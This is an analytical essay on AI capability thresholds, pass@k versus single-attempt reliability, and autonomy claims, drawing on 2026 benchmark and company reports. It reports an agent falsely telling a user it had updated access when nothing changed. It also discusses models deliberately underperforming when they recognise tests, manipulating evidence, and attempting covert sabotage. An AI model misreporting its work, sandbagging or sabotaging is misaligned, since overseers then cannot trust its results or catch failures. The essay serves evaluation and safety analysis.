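On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The statement is compatible with the Mythos 5.2 card from the day before, which judged a single model.

There is a good case for letting a warning rest on expected results, because a warning that has to wait for observed results may come too late for the work it should affect. Zinner points out that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. In an earlier amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

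However, others cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and its forecasts for them were among the evidence METR could not publish. The policy also does not state how confident Anthropic must be before it "expects" a doubling. One company might wait until a doubling was more likely than not, while another might declare the threshold met at a 10% chance. If Anthropic stated a probability and a date, others could compare the forecast with what happened.

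### When every model crosses the line

A low cut-off stops being useful if every new model is above it. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and a test flags all the dangerous ones and 40% of the harmless ones. A flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 5%, and an unflagged model is safe. If the test flags every model, the probability stays at 2% and the result can't change anyone's decision.

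Something like this has happened with tests of AI research ability. *wunan's shortform* quotes a thread complaining that an Anthropic system card described all its tests of this kind as close to saturation, meaning models were near the top score. Such a test can no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. METR also notes that the benchmarks behind its November estimate are increasingly saturated.

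One answer is to use several thresholds with increasingly strong responses, from closer monitoring to a halt to release. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding precautions. Another answer is to count only what a model adds to what people could already do. In its threshold for replacing scarce experts, Anthropic compares models with a world where the best AI available is from 2023, so the baseline doesn't change as other models improve.

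Companies may also move a threshold once a model reaches it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects this to happen when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. Anthropic revised its threshold for replacing scarce experts in May 2026, and Mowshowitz worries that the new version does not cover other routes to the same harm. A developer may change a threshold because it has learned that the old one was a poor sign of danger, but the change is more convincing if the developer makes it before seeing the next model's results.

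### Models that underperform in tests

An upper bound also assumes that the model tries. If a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, hundreds of failures show only what it was willing to do. Suppose that testers initially see a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and think that one in ten dangerous models would hide the ability completely. Even after an unlimited number of failures, the probability of danger would still be

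0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

That figure is above the 1% threshold at which the developer of the break-in agent should act, and more attempts of the same kind can't lower the figure.

Testers need different evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in real work or studies of its internal computations. These methods may also miss things, but not all of them fail for the same reason as an ordinary test. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It plans to study its models' internal computations when assessing how they behave, and to test whether its methods would catch deliberate deception. For highly capable models, it recommends considering that AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence.

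### Harms that require reliable execution

The break-in example gave the criminal 50 free attempts. Many attempts at harm have a cost for the attacker, because a failure may alert the defenders. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each failure leads with probability *d* to someone noticing and stopping the attacker, the overall chance of success is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If an attacker succeeds on 5% of attempts and can keep trying until defenders notice a failure, the chance of eventual success is 34% when defenders notice a tenth of the failures and under 10% when they notice half. If they notice half, the attacker needs a single-attempt success rate of 33% to have an even chance. Covert sabotage by an AI system is similar, since one noticed failure could end it. It may also consist of many steps that all have to work, and twenty steps with a 90% success rate each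 give only a 12% chance overall.

For such harms, an isolated success is weaker evidence of danger than the criminal's 92% suggests. To rule them out, a developer still needs an upper bound, but it should be on the chance of completing the whole task before anyone intervenes. The developer also needs good evidence that defenders would notice failures, and must account for all the copies of a model that could try at the same time.

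Research is at the other extreme, because a failed experiment usually does no damage and people can pick out the good results. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now use AI to try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

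## Capability claims and autonomy claims

An AI system can greatly speed up research while people choose its tasks, select its good results and repair the rest. The claim that the system can do the research by itself is different, but people often word the two claims the same way.

### The argument, premise by premise

The supervisor and the manager in the refund example needed different evidence, for reasons that fit into five steps:

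1. Making a capability claim means saying that a system can produce a certain result under stated conditions.
2. Those conditions may include several attempts and someone who can recognise a good result. If they do, a high pass@*k* is enough to support the claim.
3. Making an autonomy claim means saying that people can leave the work to the system, so that nobody will select, repair or repeat its results.
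4. If nobody does those things, every wrong result that the system submits takes effect.
5. Pass@*k* doesn't reveal how often that will happen. A system has a pass@20 of 99% if it succeeds in every attempt at 99% of the tasks, but also if it succeeds in only about 21% of its attempts at each task.

A capability claim can rest on pass@*k*, while an autonomy claim needs a high success rate on a single attempt. The required rate depends on how much harm a failure would do.

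The second step can be defended against the objection that a system that produces one good result in a thousand tries may just be lucky. The claim "this model finds a valid proof within 1,000 tries if a proof checker selects it" is not misleading, because it states both the number of tries and the need for a checker. It becomes misleading when a company publishes only "this model finds a valid proof."

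The third step sets a strict standard, since employers review the work of most employees and still call them independent. A company can make a weaker claim, for example that an agent needs a person only to approve its actions. It can test that claim with an approver present, as in the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose.

Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" differently, treating it as a design decision. They describe an agent that works through large volumes of sums in the background with a calculator as its only tool. It is highly autonomous in their sense, although it can do very little.

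### One agent in four jobs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each of four jobs, and the attempts are independent. Its pass@20 is then 98.8% for every job. The table shows what happens if no one intervenes and the agent can make up to 20 attempts, but retries only when it receives a signal that the previous attempt failed.

| Job | Check before the result takes effect | Right result | Wrong result | No result |
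|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | a program that accepts only valid proofs | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Changing a program's code | tests that accept 5% of wrong changes | 83% | 17% | under 1% |
| Refunding a customer | none | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Deleting outdated customer records | none | 20% | 80% | 0% |

For the proof, the capability claim and the autonomy claim are almost the same, because the checker rejects every bad attempt and a rejected proof wastes only computing time. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but can do so once, before the agent starts.

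With code, the answer depends on the tests. If the tests accepted only 1% of wrong changes, 96% of the accepted changes would be right. The tests would also have to cover the faults that matter. If an agent keeps writing changes with the same security hole, a test suite that doesn't check for that hole won't catch it.

The refund agent gets no signal when the amount is wrong, so its first result goes to the customer. A customer who received too little may complain, but one who received too much may not. The shop can correct the mistakes it hears about, so it can accept a lower success rate for refunds than for deleting records.

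Even a capability claim about the deletion must refer to the first attempt, unless the owner changes the job. The owner could have the agent work on a copy and have a program compare the remaining records with a list of those the company must keep. The deletion would then resemble the code change, because the result would be checked before any damage was done.

### Agents that check and retry their own work

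The proof and the code change suggest a strong reply to the argument. An agent with its own checker doesn't need a person to select outputs or repeat attempts. It can fail most of its attempts and still submit good work nearly every time. Programmers also run their code and fix crashes before handing it over, and nobody counts the failed drafts against them.

This reply is correct, so testers should count everything an agent does between receiving a task and submitting a result as one attempt. An autonomy claim still needs reliability in each attempt, but failures before submission no longer count against it. The checker can be another AI agent, but its help counts as part of the product only if that agent comes with the product, because a buyer who has to supply it is doing some of the work.

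Pass@20 doesn't measure whether an agent can check its own work, because testers use the answer key to find a correct attempt among the 20. To measure self-checking, they have to grade only the result the agent chooses to submit. An agent tested this way will do well if it can recognise its failures, the task is within its ability, failed attempts have no lasting effects, and it has time to try again.

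Recognising failures is the hardest condition to meet outside fields with mechanical checkers. Most of the models that Cuadron and Gupta tested accepted at least 77% of wrong code. If the agent in the table used such a model instead of tests, less than a quarter of the changes it submitted would be right, even if the model accepted every correct change. That is barely better than the 20% it achieves without checking. More retries would not help, because the model would approve most wrong changes the first time it checked them.

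Retrying can also make a wrong submission more likely when the agent can't do the task at all, because every attempt gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong result. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong results, the agent submits one 5% of the time with one attempt, 14% with up to three and 64% with up to 20. An agent that retries freely therefore needs a way to decide when to stop and hand the task over.

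Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined whether software can tell these situations apart. Some developers use programs that read an agent's actions partway through a task and predict whether it will fail, so they can stop the run, retry it or switch to another model. On runs from SWE-bench Verified, such predictors had an AUROC of about 0.62, not far above guessing. A score based only on how hard other models found the issue reached 0.92. Once Assunção controlled for the issue's difficulty and the model's ability, reading the run added almost nothing to the prediction.

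In a small pilot with repeated runs, the same model often solved an issue in some runs and failed it in others. Retrying can fix those failures but not failures on issues beyond the model's ability, and current predictors can't distinguish the two. Choosing different models for particular issues brought no gain on new runs. A selector that knew every outcome in advance and picked a model that succeeded whenever there was one would beat the best single model, but only by as much as random variation between runs would produce.

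Self-checking can therefore make a system autonomous on proofs, and on code with tests that someone has shown to be good. For other work, the developer has to show that the checker works before relying on retries.

### The same models under three rules

Customer service and office support rarely have such a checker. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Microsoft and several universities, presents Thinkingbox-Bench, the set of business tasks on which Milletarì and Kundu studied the effects of training. Its 507 tasks cover an online shop, hotel bookings, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm.

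Each task begins with a fixed request, such as a customer asking for a refund on part of an order. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer or employee, reveals further facts only if the agent asks, and sends at most ten follow-up messages. The agent must follow a company policy of roughly 950 to 3,700 words while it looks up and changes records. A program then compares the database with the one correct final state, and the attempt fails if a change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. In 30 tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a requirement, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel.

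Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task and restored the original database before each attempt. They did not test the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose three buyers use these results to decide which models "can do" the work. One has an excellent checker and requires a pass@20 of at least 85%. Another gives each task a single attempt and requires a pass@1 of at least 60%. The third wants the same request to succeed every time and requires a pass^20 of at least 40%. These cut-offs are examples and do not come from the benchmark. The table lists every model that meets at least one cut-off.

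| Model | pass@20 | pass@1 | pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Cut-offs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | pass@20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | pass@20 and pass@1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.3% | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 | pass@20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 59.2% | 25.4% | 102 | pass@20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | pass@20 and pass@1 |
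| Claude Opus 5 | 79.1% | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | pass@1 and pass^20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | pass^20 |

No model satisfies both the buyer with the checker and the buyer who wants consistency, so none clears all three cut-offs. Kimi-K3 ranks first on pass@20 but sixth on pass^20. GPT-6 Astra ranks second on pass^20, fifth on pass@1 and eleventh on pass@20.

The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 all include the pass@1 cut-off of 60%, so a different sample of tasks could have reversed any of these four verdicts. The result for pass^20 is much firmer, because the intervals for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both start above 42%, while GPT-5.4's ends below 35%.

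Most figures in the pass^20 column come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. Li and colleagues preferred this shortcut because the unbiased estimate gives zero for any task with a failure in 20 attempts, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. The shortcut gives a task with 19 successes about a third of full credit, so it raises the scores of models that fail only once or twice on many tasks. Kimi-K3 passed only 68 tasks, or 13.4%, in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5's figure exactly matches the share of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts (241 tasks), so it seems to include no partial credit. GPT-6 Astra passed 45.6% of tasks in all 20 attempts, and it and Opus 5 are still the only two models above 40% by this count.

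### Where the failures gather

If Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts at every task, its pass^20 would have been 0.03%. The actual figure is more than a thousand times higher because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. It passed 241 tasks every time, failed 106 every time and had mixed results on the other 160. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks and succeeded in about 55% of its attempts at those tasks.

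This pattern matters for an autonomy claim even when the average success rate is the same. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about a point apart on pass@1. If requests were spread evenly across all 507 tasks, either model would fail about one in three, so neither is ready to do all of this work unattended. But a company that wanted to hand over only part of the work could list 241 tasks on which Opus 5 never failed, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4.

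Some tasks got onto that list by luck, so the company would need to retest every task on it before leaving them to the agent. Twenty successes in 20 attempts at a task support a claim of only about an 86% success rate, and a model with a true success rate of 95% will succeed on all 20 more than a third of the time.

It would also need a separate list for each kind of business. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.7% of attempts at the shop's tasks but only 50.0% at hotel bookings, where GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68.1%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% at the shop but only 8.3% in car insurance. Saying that one of these models "can do customer service" would leave out differences between businesses that are larger than the differences between most of the leading models.

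### Failures that look finished

Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 93.9% would be valuable to a company that could recognise the good attempts and undo the bad ones. To see how hard that would be, Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 85%, the agent had closed the conversation normally. In 81%, it had also used a tool that changes records, and in 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. An agent that retried only when one of these signs of success was missing would catch a third of its failures and submit the rest.

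In one failed attempt, an employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to edit. The tool returned an error because the employee already had some access. The agent told the employee that it had updated the access, although nothing had changed. It should have removed the old permission, granted the new one and recorded the change in a support ticket.

The person asking may not notice a failure either. A simulated shop customer whose parcel had not arrived asked about an existing ticket. The agent found the ticket and reported its status correctly. The customer replied that this solved the problem, so a satisfaction survey would have counted the conversation as a success. But the shop's policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, and the agent had left it open.

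Some evidence also suggests that self-checking could improve. In 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 97% of GPT-6 Astra's, the record contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed search from which the agent had not recovered. Li and colleagues warn that these events need not have caused the failures, and their sorting rule assigns every failure with such an event to this category. But a checker that reads the whole record would often find a warning sign that is missing from the final message. It is unclear whether the checker could tell serious errors from harmless ones, because agents also encounter errors in attempts that succeed.

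Better checking would not be enough to make a system with a high pass@20 dependable. In 43% of the failed attempts, the database contained an unwanted change, such as a duplicate ticket. A real company would have to find and reverse such changes before the next attempt.

The benchmark's methods may account for some of the inconsistency. The simulated customer words replies differently from run to run and sometimes invents facts. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages as unsupported or contradictory, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked. Server errors also count as failures. But real customers would be harder to serve consistently than the simulated ones, who always cooperate and never change their minds. In 477 of the tasks, the graders also don't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that issues the right refund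 but reports the wrong amount still passes.

### Research tasks finished without human help

Figures from real work can show how often people step in, which a benchmark with simulated users can't. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

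This is a capability claim because the definition includes human direction. According to the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Both statements can be true, since an intern who needs correcting on most long assignments can still be useful.

In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with estimates of how often coding agents finish researchers' tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

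| Tasks | Period | Finished without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs trained models for users | August to mid-October | 25% |

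These estimates are closer to an autonomy claim than most benchmark scores, because they exclude successes that needed help. They are also easy to misread. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the last figure as agents failing 75% of such coding tasks, but that 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. For example, if agents finished 25 of 100 tasks alone and another 45 with a correction, only 30 would have failed.

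A researcher may intervene because they have changed their mind about the experiment, even if the agent isn't failing. Work done without an intervention may still have been checked, since a researcher can let an agent finish and then discard the result. For the September report, another AI system judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If agents' mistakes tend to be hard to spot, leaving out the uncertain cases could make the success rate look too high.

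The rise since March may not come entirely from better agents. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. If they have learned which tasks agents handle well, the rate rises without any improvement in the models. If they now assign harder tasks of the same length, the figures understate the improvement. A change of method doesn't explain the increase, because OpenAI applied the same updated method to both March and October.

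The difference between 79% and 25% is a reason to make autonomy claims about particular kinds of work. Even at 79%, agents needed help with or failed about one monitoring task in five, and whether that is acceptable depends on who would notice a missed fault and how much computing time it would waste. The figures don't show how results vary when agents repeat the same task. At October's rate, a researcher who hands over ten tasks of two to four hours can expect to step in on five or six of them or see them fail, and the average doesn't show which ones.
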